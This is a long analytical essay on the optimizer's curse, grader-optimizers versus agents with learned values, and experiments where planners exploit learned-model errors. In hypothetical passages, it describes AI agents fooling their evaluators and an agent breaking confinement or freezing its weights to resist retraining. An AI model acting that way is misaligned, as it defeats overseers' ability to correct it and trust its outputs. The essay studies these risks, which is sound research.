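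Suppose p is a plan to build a superintelligent program so persuasive that anyone who imagines it in detail wants to build it. If a diamond-seeking agent worked through p, the program would trick it into giving p an enormous score. Let q be the act of working through p. The agent has to decide whether to do q before it can know what score it would give p. Its world model predicts that q would leave it deceived and with few diamonds, so V(W(q)) is low. Turner illustrates this by giving q a score of −1 and p the largest integer that a computer can store. The agent drops the idea without ever computing the enormous score and works on its methods for making diamonds.

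By the same reasoning, the agent would decide against comparing every possible plan, because it would have to consider the most deceptive ones and spend effort defending itself against them. Turner quotes a warning against building a toaster with one part that heats the bread and another that cools it, and such an agent would waste resources in the same way. He therefore expects reflective agents to avoid such searches whatever their goals are.

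Vivek Hebbar, who discussed the posts with Turner, suggested that an agent can regard its own evaluations as mistaken because it is loyal to an ideal standard that its evaluator only approximates. Such an agent would give a low score to the plan "search widely and do whatever scores highest", because it would expect the winner to be one of its evaluator's mistakes. Turner didn't think people have such a standard in addition to their shards. He thought it was enough for the agent to want diamonds and to predict that being tricked would lead to fewer of them.

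To avoid a dangerous line of thought in this way, the agent must recognise it from a brief description, before following it, and must have an accurate view of its own weaknesses. A persuasive superintelligence has obvious warning signs, but a liemond may have none. If nothing in the agent separates liemonds from diamonds, its world model predicts that working on the liemond plan will lead to a large heap of what it counts as diamonds. Thinking about the plan then scores well too, so reflection does not protect the agent from a mistake it cannot recognise.

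Turner also considered whether greater intelligence would bring the problem back. He imagined Soares objecting that becoming more intelligent looks much like considering more options, which strengthens the optimizer's curse. He answered that an agent that wants diamonds would refuse any upgrade it expected to make it delude itself, because that would leave it with fewer diamonds. Turner accepted that the agent would then face its own alignment problem when it improves itself or builds successors, but he thought it would have advantages that human engineers lack and expected it to succeed.

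### Turner's pseudocode

Turner wrote a short, admittedly incomplete program to show how a planner of this kind might work. It has a world model that can also suggest changes to a plan, and a diamond shard that scores predicted consequences:

1. The agent starts with the plan of doing nothing, predicts what will follow and has the diamond shard score it.
2. It asks the world model for five modifications of the current plan.
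3. It goes through them in turn, predicts the consequences of each and accepts the first one that the shard scores higher than the current plan.
4. It repeats this until the world model can't suggest an improvement, and then carries out the plan.

The code as printed scores the old plan again where it should score the modified one, so it would never accept a change, but Turner's comments make his intention clear. For the diamond agent, doing nothing scores 0. The world model might generate a plan to go to the mine, which scores 100, and then a modified plan to take a better pickaxe there, which scores 120. If none of the next modifications scores higher, the agent carries out that plan. The plan may itself include another kind of search, such as a research project on making diamonds.

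An agent that runs ten rounds of suggestions scores at most 51 plans, counting the first. In the earlier bell-curve example of the optimizer's curse, the best-looking of 50 random plans is overrated by about 1.6 on average, compared with 3.4 for the best-looking of a million. But a world model doesn't suggest plans at random, and each improvement builds on the last. The program has no limit on the number of rounds, so an agent that kept finding improvements could end up far from any plan it would have thought of at the start.

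The program also accepts a change whenever the learned score goes up, so some critics could not see how it differed from a grader-optimizer. Turner answered that the difference lies partly in where the suggestions come from. He gave the example of an animal-welfare activist and a businessman, who think of different plans before judging any because each has spent years learning about what he cares about. In the same way, an agent rewarded for raising the output of its own diamond evaluator would know a great deal about that evaluator, and "study how the evaluator works" would readily occur to it, whereas an agent rewarded for diamonds would mostly think of plans that involve diamonds. To turn his program into a grader-optimizer, Turner would therefore change both the shard and the source of the suggestions.

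Turner drew a parallel with gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. It changes the weights in small steps that lower a measure of error called the loss, but it doesn't reliably reach the lowest loss the network could achieve. His evidence, which he credited to Pope, was that a small language model trained to imitate a larger one can reach a lower loss than it does when trained directly. That couldn't happen if direct training had already found the minimum. So a procedure that makes local improvements need not end up where an exhaustive search would. But the comparison doesn't show that a planner will stop before it reaches a plan that its value model badly overrates.

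### The errors that remain

Turner accepts that value-child can be harmed by his own mistakes. One reader imagined the boy learning from a popular neuroscience book that surgery might cure distraction, and asking a friend to operate on his brain. Turner agreed that this could happen. In that case, the boy's world model has overestimated the operation's chance of success, and his value of working hard has led him to a fatal plan. Turner claims that such errors are accidents, because the boy isn't looking for plans that he overrates. He also accepted that someone who wanted value-child to work less, and who controlled what he saw, would probably fool him.

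An agent with several values can also deceive itself, because one value can favour plans that appeal to another under false pretences. In Turner's example, a person's liking for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to dwell on the idea that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people, which appeals to their altruism. People call this motivated reasoning. Here one part of the agent does produce plans tuned to another part's judgement, much as a grader-optimizer does. Turner expected the problem to disappear once an agent became intelligent enough for the conflict between its values to be settled, but he didn't describe how that would happen.

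A reader of the posts worried that a small increase in the strength of one value could suddenly make a terrible plan attractive, such as killing everyone to take their candy. Turner agreed that such shifts were likely and called them a key source of danger. He thought many other changes in the strengths of values would be harmless, and wanted to learn which changes were dangerous. He also thought some values would be dangerous even if the agent never fooled itself. A superintelligent agent that cared mainly about paperclips, for example, would be fatal to people.

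He also had trouble defining his central term, "grader-optimizer". When asked for a general definition, he suggested that a grader-optimizer plans around what its evaluator would output, while other agents use evaluations to favour or reject particular plans. He said that none of his attempts was sufficient and that he had relied on examples instead. In another exchange, someone asked a defender of agents with values of their own whether such agents were obviously the more promising route. The defender answered that they weren't and only seemed so on balance.

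### The premises in dispute

Turner and those who agree with him accept that learned values will misjudge some plans and that choosing the highest-scoring plan favours overrated ones. They reject the premise that a capable agent must decide by ranking whatever plans it can find by their learned scores. They think the agent's values also determine which plans it thinks of, how long it searches and which lines of thought it avoids.

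They also dispute that greater capability implies greater exposure to errors in the value model. A more capable agent could compare more plans, but it could also predict more accurately which searches would mislead it, and so might avoid them. Turner speculated that training in varied and changing conditions would tend to produce agents that reflect in this way. He had no experiment to support this, and his main evidence was that people already plan like this. But people can't compare millions of plans, so their caution has never been tested on a search of that size.

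## The view that both kinds of agent remain exposed

Turner compared a grader-optimizer, which looks for plans that fool its evaluator, with an agent that wants diamonds. Several commenters on his posts thought the comparison was unfair because it allowed for mistakes in the evaluator but assumed that the diamond agent had ended up wanting the right thing. They argued that engineers will get both the evaluator and the agent's values slightly wrong, and that a strong planner can turn either mistake into an outcome the engineers would reject.

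### Shah's argument from selection

Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, argued that a useful AI must select its plans very strongly, whatever happens inside it, because few plans achieve anything difficult. An alignment proposal therefore has to explain why the selection will favour good outcomes. In nearly every proposal Shah thought promising, the explanation was that people provide information about what is good, and this information determines what the selection favours. The danger is that some of this information gets lost or distorted on the way.

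A grader-optimizer exploits errors in its evaluator, while an agent with its own values can have errors in the values themselves. Shah imagined a boy whose mother tries to make him care about working hard, but who comes to care about doing difficult things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He is doing exactly what he values, without fooling anyone. Shah thought a perfect evaluator and a perfectly instilled goal were equally unrealistic, and it wasn't obvious to him which would do less harm when imperfect.

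Turner replied that an agent's values could survive small defects, such as the loss of one of his candy rules. Shah agreed but worried about a different kind of flaw. Engineers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reward a plan that did produce diamonds but came from the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah pointed out that if values direct an agent's search, as Turner held, a wrong value will direct it too.

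Shah and Turner were describing different flaws. Shah's quartz example shows a flaw in the concept, like the swap of candy for flowers in Turner's own example, and Turner's tolerance for missing rules doesn't cover that kind of flaw.

### How many things have to go right

Charles Foster, who had commented on drafts of Turner's posts, defended agents with their own values in an exchange with Shah. He argued that engineers building a grader-optimizer need both an agent that cares about the evaluator's verdict and an evaluator that the agent can't exploit. For a diamond agent, they only need an agent that cares about diamonds. Either agent needs a correct concept of its target, but Foster saw no reason why "diamond" should be much harder to teach than "the evaluator". He expected that once the agent cared about diamonds, it would work on its own defences against being fooled.

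Shah accepted the count but not the conclusion. He thought both tasks came from a single deeper problem, that of correctly judging an AI's plans. If engineers can't do this during training, they will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values. For example, an agent rewarded for holding a picture of a diamond in front of its camera is learning to collect pictures. If engineers can judge the plans correctly, they already have the robust evaluator that a grader-optimizer needs. Shah admitted that this argument was loose, because judgement that is 80% of the way to perfect might be enough to instil good values, while a grader-optimizer might need better than 99%.

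That possibility is the best reason to prefer Foster's side. During training, the engineers judge a limited number of plans from an agent that may still be fairly weak. A grader-optimizer's evaluator must keep judging plans after the agent has become much more capable, while the agent keeps looking for plans that the evaluator misjudges.

Shah replied that an agent with its own values also isn't automatically safe as it gets smarter. He thought that if people could edit their own brains, several would be careless enough to destroy themselves. An agent would avoid this by reflecting on its values and thinking ahead about what an upgrade might do to them. A good evaluator could require the same caution, for instance by rejecting any plan that makes the AI far more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. Foster objected that this works only if the evaluator grades some cautious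 plan higher than every plan that would trick it. Shah agreed, but didn't see how this favoured either design.

They also discussed what the evaluator gets to see. Suppose a plan says to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. An outside evaluator that sees only this instruction is easy to trick, whereas an agent judging its own plan probably knows what the sequence is for. Shah agreed that this is an advantage over a poor evaluator, but said a good one would also see the reasoning that produced the plan, and perhaps the agent's whole training history. He added that engineers need the same access when they train an agent to have good values, since otherwise they won't know what they are rewarding.

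Foster thought the deeper problem was understanding an AI's internal reasons for its decisions. Engineers who understood those reasons could reinforce the right ones during training and check whether a grader-optimizer liked a plan because it had found a trick. But he pointed out that the grader-optimizer would still want high grades, so they would have to keep restraining it for as long as they used it.

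### Agents that can doubt their own judgement

Turner criticized grader-optimizers for working against themselves, since one part of the system tries to fool another. Shah thought this depended on whether the agent could think about its own evaluations.

An agent that can't do better by its own standards by ignoring its evaluator has no way to regard that evaluator as mistaken. Shah's example was AIXI, an idealized theoretical AI agent that chooses whatever actions lead to the highest expected reward. AIXI's reward signal comes from outside, but ignoring the signal would not help AIXI by its own standards. Shah said it makes no sense to speak of errors in such an agent's evaluator or values unless someone outside the agent supplies the standard. Foster agreed that he had claimed too much on this point.

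Shah argued that agents of both designs can doubt their own evaluations if they can think about them. He imagined an AI that wants diamonds, runs many factories, and finds a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At its scale even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is enormous, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency puts pressure on its concept of a diamond, and it spends effort making that concept more robust. Shah saw little difference between this AI and an agent whose evaluator is under pressure.

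Foster replied that the wish for diamonds would also guide how the AI thought about the problem. It might look for savings that raised no doubt about purity, or refuse to relax its standard until it found a way to stop itself from relaxing it again. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would end up accepting roughly the level of impurity it had known when it formed its concept of a diamond.

Shah then described similar caution in a man whose only goal is to feel that he has made a lot of diamonds. The man will never decide to make real ones. But before he puts electrodes in his brain to produce the feeling, he may study neuroscience and consciousness to make sure that the person who has the feeling afterwards will still be him. He is protecting his goal from error just as the diamond agent does, though nobody else would want him to have that goal.

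Foster wrote that an AI doesn't care about the gap between its own values and human values, and that it has no special motive to do things that score well by its values and badly by ours, and no motive to widen the gap. Shah replaced the AI's values with the evaluator's grades in that paragraph and asked which sentence had become false. He also challenged Foster to describe a way for a grader-optimizer to fail that had no counterpart for an agent with its own values. If a grader-optimizer alters its own brain so that it seems to have lots of diamonds, the counterpart is an AI that was rewarded when it saw diamonds, came to value seeing them, and makes the same alteration.

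The counterpart exists only because training gave the second AI the wrong value. Foster argued that a grader-optimizer will try to manipulate its evaluator even if training produces exactly the motivation the engineers intended. Shah answered that if everything goes to plan, the evaluator can't be manipulated. They disagreed about whether the plan includes a sound evaluator. If it does, the two designs look alike, but if engineers can at best give an AI the motivation they chose, Foster's design has the advantage.

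Shah also listed precautions that he thought would make any combination of planner and evaluator safer:

- The evaluator should understand how the planner arrived at each plan.
- The planner should keep to plans like those the evaluator has experience of.
- The evaluator should judge a plan by its present beliefs and not by predicting its own later verdict. Otherwise it may approve a plan to trigger a numerical fault that makes its score infinite.
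- The evaluator should improve as the planner does.

He thought an agent with its own values needed all of these as much as a grader-optimizer did. Either kind of agent will miss some good plans that nobody has thought of if it follows the rule of keeping to familiar plans.

### Byrnes on the programmer's point of view

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thought Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators, which never change, can't lower a plan's grade for being sketchy, and have to grade an enormous range of strange plans. Byrnes suggested an evaluator that compares each plan with a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and takes a weighted average of the grades. Removing a few of the patterns would probably have little effect, so the tolerance for small flaws that Turner attributed to values isn't unique to values.

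Byrnes then considered a programmer who wants diamonds. If the programmer relies on an evaluator, the AI will pursue diamonds as the evaluator understands them, and if he gives the AI its own values, it will pursue diamonds as it understands them. Either understanding can differ from his. In the second case, the AI thinks it has found a wonderful new way to make diamonds, while the programmer thinks it has found a loophole. This second design seems free of conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer. Byrnes added that the AI decides which inputs are adversarial, so it has no reason to avoid a plan that only the programmer would call a trick.

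After further discussion with Byrnes, Turner wrote that their apparent disagreement had come from his own unclear writing, and he added a note to his essay clarifying what counts as a grader-optimizer. The clarification settled whether an agent with its own values may evaluate plans. The programmer's problem remains, because it doesn't depend on the term's definition.

Turner did respond to that problem elsewhere, when someone suggested that, from a human's point of view, an agent with values searches for plans that its values overrate. He compared this to saying that a child who likes mocha, and whose father likes latte, is searching for differences between their tastes, which he thought misdescribed the child. He accepted that an AI that wants paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people who value love, but he attributed this to the AI taking control and leaving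 no resources for anything else, not to the optimizer's curse.

His distinction correctly describes the AI's motives, but it gives the diamond agent's designers little reassurance. The agent spends its whole budget on liemonds whether or not it was looking for a gap between its values and theirs.

### Dai's argument from human history

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, questioned how much protection reflection gives. People think about their own thinking and usually consider only a few plans, as Turner recommends, yet they still fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Dai asked whether an agent that rules out some plans isn't still picking the highest-scoring plan from the rest, with some risk of being fooled by one of them.

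Turner replied that most of these cases involve other people trying to deceive the victim. Someone planning a trip to the shops has no such opponent. He accepted that a reflective agent might still find a plan that fooled it, but asked how large the risk was and said he usually considers at most three plans at a time.

Dai thought that many strange religions and philosophies had come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner partly agreed. He now thought dangerous thoughts were somewhat more common than he had assumed, but suggested that major religions had probably evolved to be persuasive as they spread, without anyone designing them for that. This would be another form of selection from outside the individual mind.

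Dai's main concern was scale. To be as capable as human society, an AI might have to search as much as that whole society does, or more, and in less familiar territory. Suppose one line of thought in a million leads to a bad idea that the thinker finds convincing. Someone who follows a thousand lines of thought has about a 0.1% chance of meeting one. A system that follows ten billion will meet about ten thousand, and if its caution screens out 99% of them, a hundred will get through. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody in the debate offered an estimate. They also leave out one of human society's defences, which is that people criticize one another's ideas. A single AI might lack independent critics, or it might be much better than people at spotting its own mistakes.

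Dai also argued that an AI might lose to an equally powerful one if it holds back from searching for the best plan. Turner thought the opposite, because an exhaustive search wastes effort. Both could be right, because an agent might do better by searching more widely than a cautious one does, but worse by searching everywhere. Dai suggested working out what makes reasoning correct, so that people and AIs would know which thoughts are safe to pursue.

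Another commenter argued that reflection could bring back the problem Turner hoped it would solve. He imagined value-child moving to a tropical island during a pandemic, where the child has to study alone while his grandmother bakes him cakes. Most of the habits that made him work hard no longer apply. If he is clever, he will notice what those habits were for, adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it directly. That makes him far more capable on the island, but he now has a goal that he can maximize, and his summary of his old habits may be wrong. In the same way, a kind person might sum up many decent impulses in a single moral theory and then do terrible things in its name. This is speculation about minds that nobody has built, but developers do want agents that adapt quickly to new surroundings.

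### Mistakes by whose standard

The idea that an agent can avoid its own mistakes assumes a standard by which they are mistakes. In Hebbar's proposal, the agent pursues an idealized standard that its evaluator only estimates. His example was coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Such an agent would also willingly replace its evaluator with one it expected to estimate the standard more accurately.

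One participant found this tempting but couldn't say what his own ideal standard was. He had read about coherent extrapolated volition on a blog, and wondered what he could have been approximating before that. He could also change his mind about whether it was a good ideal. He still believed his judgement could be fooled, because he had done things he later regretted and had seen other people taken in by propaganda. Someone else proposed a simpler standard, under which an agent makes a mistake whenever it rates a plan higher in foresight than in hindsight. A person who is persuaded to try coffee and then finds it disgusting has made such a mistake, and no ideal is needed to identify it.

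On any of these accounts, one can split the error in a plan's score into two parts. Write R(p) for the score the agent would give a plan if it knew the real consequences and had reflected on them fully. Then, in the earlier notation,

e(p) = [V(W(p)) − R(p)] + [R(p) − U(p)]

The first bracket covers errors by the agent's own standards, which it would disown on reflection. The second covers errors by the designers' standards only, because the agent would stand by its judgement after learning everything about the plan. Value-child's brain surgery belongs in the first bracket, because he wanted to work harder and would have refused the surgery if he had foreseen the result. Shah's boy who takes courses that are too hard belongs mainly in the second, because he may know that his grades will suffer and still prefer the harder courses.

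The liemond can belong to either category, depending on whether an agent that makes quick judgements by appearance would insist on carbon crystals after reflection.

| Plan and agent | Score at first, V(W(p)) | Score on reflection, R(p) | Worth to the designers, U(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 diamonds, either agent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 liemonds, agent that cares about carbon | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
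| 100,000 liemonds, agent that cares about appearance | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Both agents start with the same scores and would make the same choice without checking. If they check, the agent that cares about carbon finds that its quick judgement was wrong and goes to the mine. The agent that cares about appearance also checks carefully, confirms that the stones are clear, hard and glittering, and makes them. It may know exactly what liemonds are made of, but that won't change its choice unless it also cares about the difference.

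Reflection can therefore remove what the agent considers errors but not what its designers consider errors, and it may even make the latter harder to correct. Foster acknowledged that an agent wanting to preserve its values might break out of confinement or freeze its own weights to prevent further training. To an agent that values liemonds, a correction from the engineers would look like a plan that leads to fewer diamonds.

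Further thought would not lead a grader-optimizer to reject most of its tricks either. Evaluation-child would not turn against the blackboard scribbles, because he wants only a high grade. Turner is right that an agent with good values would reject such a plan, but Shah and Byrnes are right that an agent with slightly wrong values might not.

The impure diamonds don't fit neatly into either bracket. The AI has no settled view of how much impurity is too much, so R(p) depends on how it decides. Soares had a similar worry about an agent sorting out its muddled values. Two agents with the same training could reflect in different orders and draw the line in different places, and each agent's factories would then produce whatever that agent counted as a diamond.

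## What longer search does to planners that use learned models

If a planner's search finds the errors in its learned models, its choices should get worse when it searches longer. Researchers have tested this, or something close to it, with simulated robots and Go programs. Some planners get worse and others improve, depending largely on where the errors are and whether the search can correct them.

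### Searching past a good plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the test on three world models that other groups had released. For each model, a network compresses a camera image into a list of numbers, its latent state, and the model predicts the latent state that a series of actions will lead to. The planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted final state is closest to the picture's latent state. The distance between the two is the plan's predicted cost.

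In a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. A plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the world model predicts one latent state per block. The planner uses a standard procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. It starts with a broad probability distribution over action sequences and draws 300 sequences from it.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner computes its cost.
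3. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences and discards the rest.
4. It refits the distribution to those 30 and draws 300 new sequences.
5. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan.

The planner scores 9,000 sequences in total, and each round concentrates on the region that scored best in the previous round. Researchers usually look only at the result of a whole episode, but Tian and colleagues carried out the plan after every round, always from the original starting position, on 148 Wall problems.

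The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted cost kept falling, but the cost the plans achieved in the simulator was lowest at around round 11 and then rose. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of a wall.

To see why, Tian and colleagues ran 50 candidate plans from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates showed up in their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors. Tripling the number of candidates per round didn't produce a significant improvement.

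In the earlier bell-curve table, a longer search always left the designers better off, even though the winning plan's error grew. That didn't happen on Wall, which suggests that the search there moved into a region where the errors were larger.

### Results for thirteen planners

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, including every task with a success score in two of the releases. Some combinations used MPPI, a related planner that averages its sampled sequences and gives more weight to those with better scores. For each combination, they took the problems that the planner solved after at least one round and measured the share that its final plan failed, which they call the adversarial rate.

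| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some round | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWM | Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
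| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWM | PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom (another two-room task) | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze (steering a point through a maze) | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

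With longer search, the same planner using the same family of world models lost half its solved problems on Wall but none on PushT or PointMaze. Changing the world model on Wall cut the cross-entropy planner's success rate from 52% to 14%. How much harm longer search does therefore depends on the particular model and task.

The adversarial rate also overstates the net harm. On Wall, the cross-entropy planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its best single round solved only about 83. The final plan solved 58, which is 64 fewer than the 122 but only about 25 fewer than the best round. The planner solved some problems in one round and failed them in another as the search moved around, and a plan that only just reaches the goal could fail a round later by chance. On Cube the success rate fell only from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom from 80% to 77%.

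### Detecting and repairing the bad plans

A planner that could recognise bad plans could reject them. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for detecting such plans and measured each by its AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The planner's own predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, a common test for unfamiliar inputs, got 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other scores that used only the prediction got 0.56 and 0.63.

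These scores fail because they measure what the planner has already optimized. It chose a plan whose predicted future appears to reach the goal, and the world model predicts a realistic future for a plan that will fail. Checking the actions helped a little on Wall, where some bad plans used actions larger than any in the training data. When Tian and colleagues limited actions to the range of the training data, success on Wall rose from 39% to 52%, but fell on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, the planner could combine ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

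Their repair compares a plan's actions with its own predicted future. They trained a small network to look at two consecutive latent states and estimate the actions that connect them. Different sets of five actions can lead from one state to the same next state, so the network can't recover each action, but on these tasks it can recover their sum. The planner adds a penalty to the cost of any plan whose actions don't match the sums that the network reads back:

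adjusted cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. A good plan ranks above a bad one if λ times the bad plan's extra mismatch is larger than the advantage the world model mistakenly gives the bad plan. The penalty can work without identifying every bad plan, as long as it pushes the search away from them while the planner is still ranking candidates.

With this check, success on Wall after all 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Success on Cube rose from 64% to 79%, and MPPI's success on Wall with the JEPA-WM model rose from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main experiments. Stopping the search at its best round gave only 56% success on Wall, and penalizing disagreement among five versions of the world model gave 61%.

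The check helped little on Reacher, where the effects of the actions don't simply add together. It brought no significant gain for the six planners with low adversarial rates, and JEPA-WM's success on PushT dropped from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend not using the check on such planners.

### The errors were in the world model

The Wall failures came from errors in the training data. In the released data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the recorded positions. The world model learned both rates and so underestimated by half how far an action would change the agent's position. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model a little further, success rose to 82% and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. The same extra training on the uncorrected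 data had almost no effect.

So the errors were in the world model, W(p) in the earlier notation, and not in the value function V. These planners had no value model learned from rewards or judgements. They scored outcomes with a fixed formula, the distance to the goal's latent state. When Tian and colleagues applied that formula to the state the simulator actually reached, it correctly scored the failed plans as far from the goal.

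The Wall results support part of the argument about learned values, because they show that a planner's preference for overrated plans can outweigh the benefit of searching longer. But they don't show that learned value models contain errors of this kind, or that a planner would reach them as easily as it did in this experiment.

The remedies also work differently for errors in values. An agent on Wall can notice that it is on the wrong side of the wall. Under the protocol that the model's developers released, the planner stops after ten rounds, the agent acts, and it then plans again from wherever it ended up. After two plans it succeeds 88% of the time, or 89% with the check on actions. A diamond agent that makes liemonds gets exactly the tray of stones it predicted, so neither looking again nor checking its actions would help. On Wall, the data contained information that could expose the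 bad plans, but the planner wasn't using it. This matches the version of the liemond story in which the agent knows about carbon but its value model ignores it.

### Value models that overrate unfamiliar actions

Evidence about learned values themselves comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out. Its value function usually has the form Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. During training, the algorithm moves each estimate towards a target:

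y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached next, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, including actions that nobody took in the recorded data.

Suppose the record contains many trips to a fork in a mine. Every trip went left, which is worth 10, but the network happens to output 50 for going right. The update uses the maximum, 50, so with γ = 0.9 the step before the fork gets a target of 45 when it should get 9. The error also passes to the step before that, and no recorded trip corrects it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two stages as selection of the optimistic error and its spread through later updates.

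*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) traced this problem to choosing actions by their estimated value without considering how accurate the estimate was, and proposed keeping the agent close to the actions in the recorded data. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing algorithms trained on records of Atari games did worse than the policy that had produced the records. The algorithms with stable value estimates did best.

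*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changed the value function itself. Its training lowers the value estimates for actions the policy favors and raises them for actions in the dataset, so that the policy's estimated expected value is below its true value. The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this method tends to underestimate values too much. The agent then passes up good actions merely because they are unfamiliar.

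*SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main difficulty in the field and lists three common remedies: staying close to the data, leaving unrecorded actions out of the training targets, and deliberate pessimism. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing actions with less uncertain estimates when computing the targets. But *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depended more on how the agent turned its value estimates into behaviour and how well that behaviour generalized, so the well-documented tendency to overrate unfamiliar actions is not always what limits an agent most.

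This is the nearest counterpart to the liemond in ordinary practice. The value model overrates something missing from its data, maximization selects it, and no feedback corrects the error. However, the maximization happens during training and compares only the actions available at each step. An agent that can act during training usually corrects such errors by trying the overrated action and finding that it yields less than predicted.

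### When planning hides or corrects errors in values

A planner can interfere with that correction. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead with a learned world model and uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. Its value estimates exceeded the rewards its policy network actually collected by 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% for a trotting simulated dog, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controls.

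They attribute the errors to a mismatch between the planner and the value function. The planner chooses the agent's actions during training, but the value function learns to predict the results of the policy network, which would act differently. In their toy example, an agent that starts on the left always finds the best outcome by looking one step ahead, so it never visits an end state that its value function overrates. When it starts on the right, the overestimate misleads it. An agent without the planner would have visited that state early in training and corrected the estimate.

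Lin and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound in which looking H steps ahead multiplies the planner's dependence on accurate values by at most γ^(H−1). With γ = 0.99, that guarantees a reduction of only 2% for three steps and 13% for fifteen. TD-MPC2 nevertheless performs well on some tasks where its values are far too high, perhaps because much of the overestimate is common to all the plans and so doesn't change their ranking. Performance on the humanoid tasks improved greatly when Lin and colleagues kept the policy network closer to the behaviour in the data.

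Planning during training helped in another experiment. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner substantially underestimated values and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. Training with the planner, which tries many random action sequences, increased exploration and partly corrected the estimates. Whether a planner improves its value model therefore depends on which states it leads the agent to visit.

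Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, studied planning after training has finished. They let an agent explore four simulated environments for the equivalent of about two hours each, then used the recorded data to train a world model and a value function, which estimates how promising each state is for reaching a given goal. A planner that looked several steps ahead usually reached more goals than a network trained to choose actions with high estimated value.

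The learned value functions contained false peaks, which are places rated higher than anywhere the agent could reach in the next few steps, although the goal is elsewhere. One was in the corner of a maze. An agent that looks only one step ahead climbs a false peak and gets stuck there. Bagatella and Martius prove that a correct value function for reaching a goal has no such peaks. They also show that, under idealized assumptions such as a perfect world model, a planner escapes every peak that its horizon is long enough to reach past. Wider peaks still trap it, and planning alone didn't fix the long tasks. For those, they built a graph of states from the exploration record and combined many short-range value estimates into a long-range one, which raised success considerably.

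Here a longer search corrects errors in a learned value model, the opposite of what happened on Wall. But the result covers only errors that trap a weak search. The proof guarantees that the planner will reach a state with a higher estimated value, and the agent benefits only if that estimate is right. If the function gave some corner of the maze a higher value than the goal, a planner with a long enough horizon would go to that corner. Bagatella and Martius also name exploitation of the world model as a risk of their method, though they found its effect modest in their experiments.

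### Holes in Go programs

Games are another way to test longer search, because their rules give the planner an exact world model. Deeper search was a main reason chess computers succeeded, but in the 1980s researchers found artificial games in which looking further ahead led to worse moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that tree search can have the same problem. In one family of artificial games, it can get worse with more search even when its evaluations are perfect, if it explores enough. A planner that gets worse with more search is therefore not always exploiting errors in its evaluations. Earlier work cited in the paper found the effect in some parts of chess but concluded that it wasn't widespread in real games.

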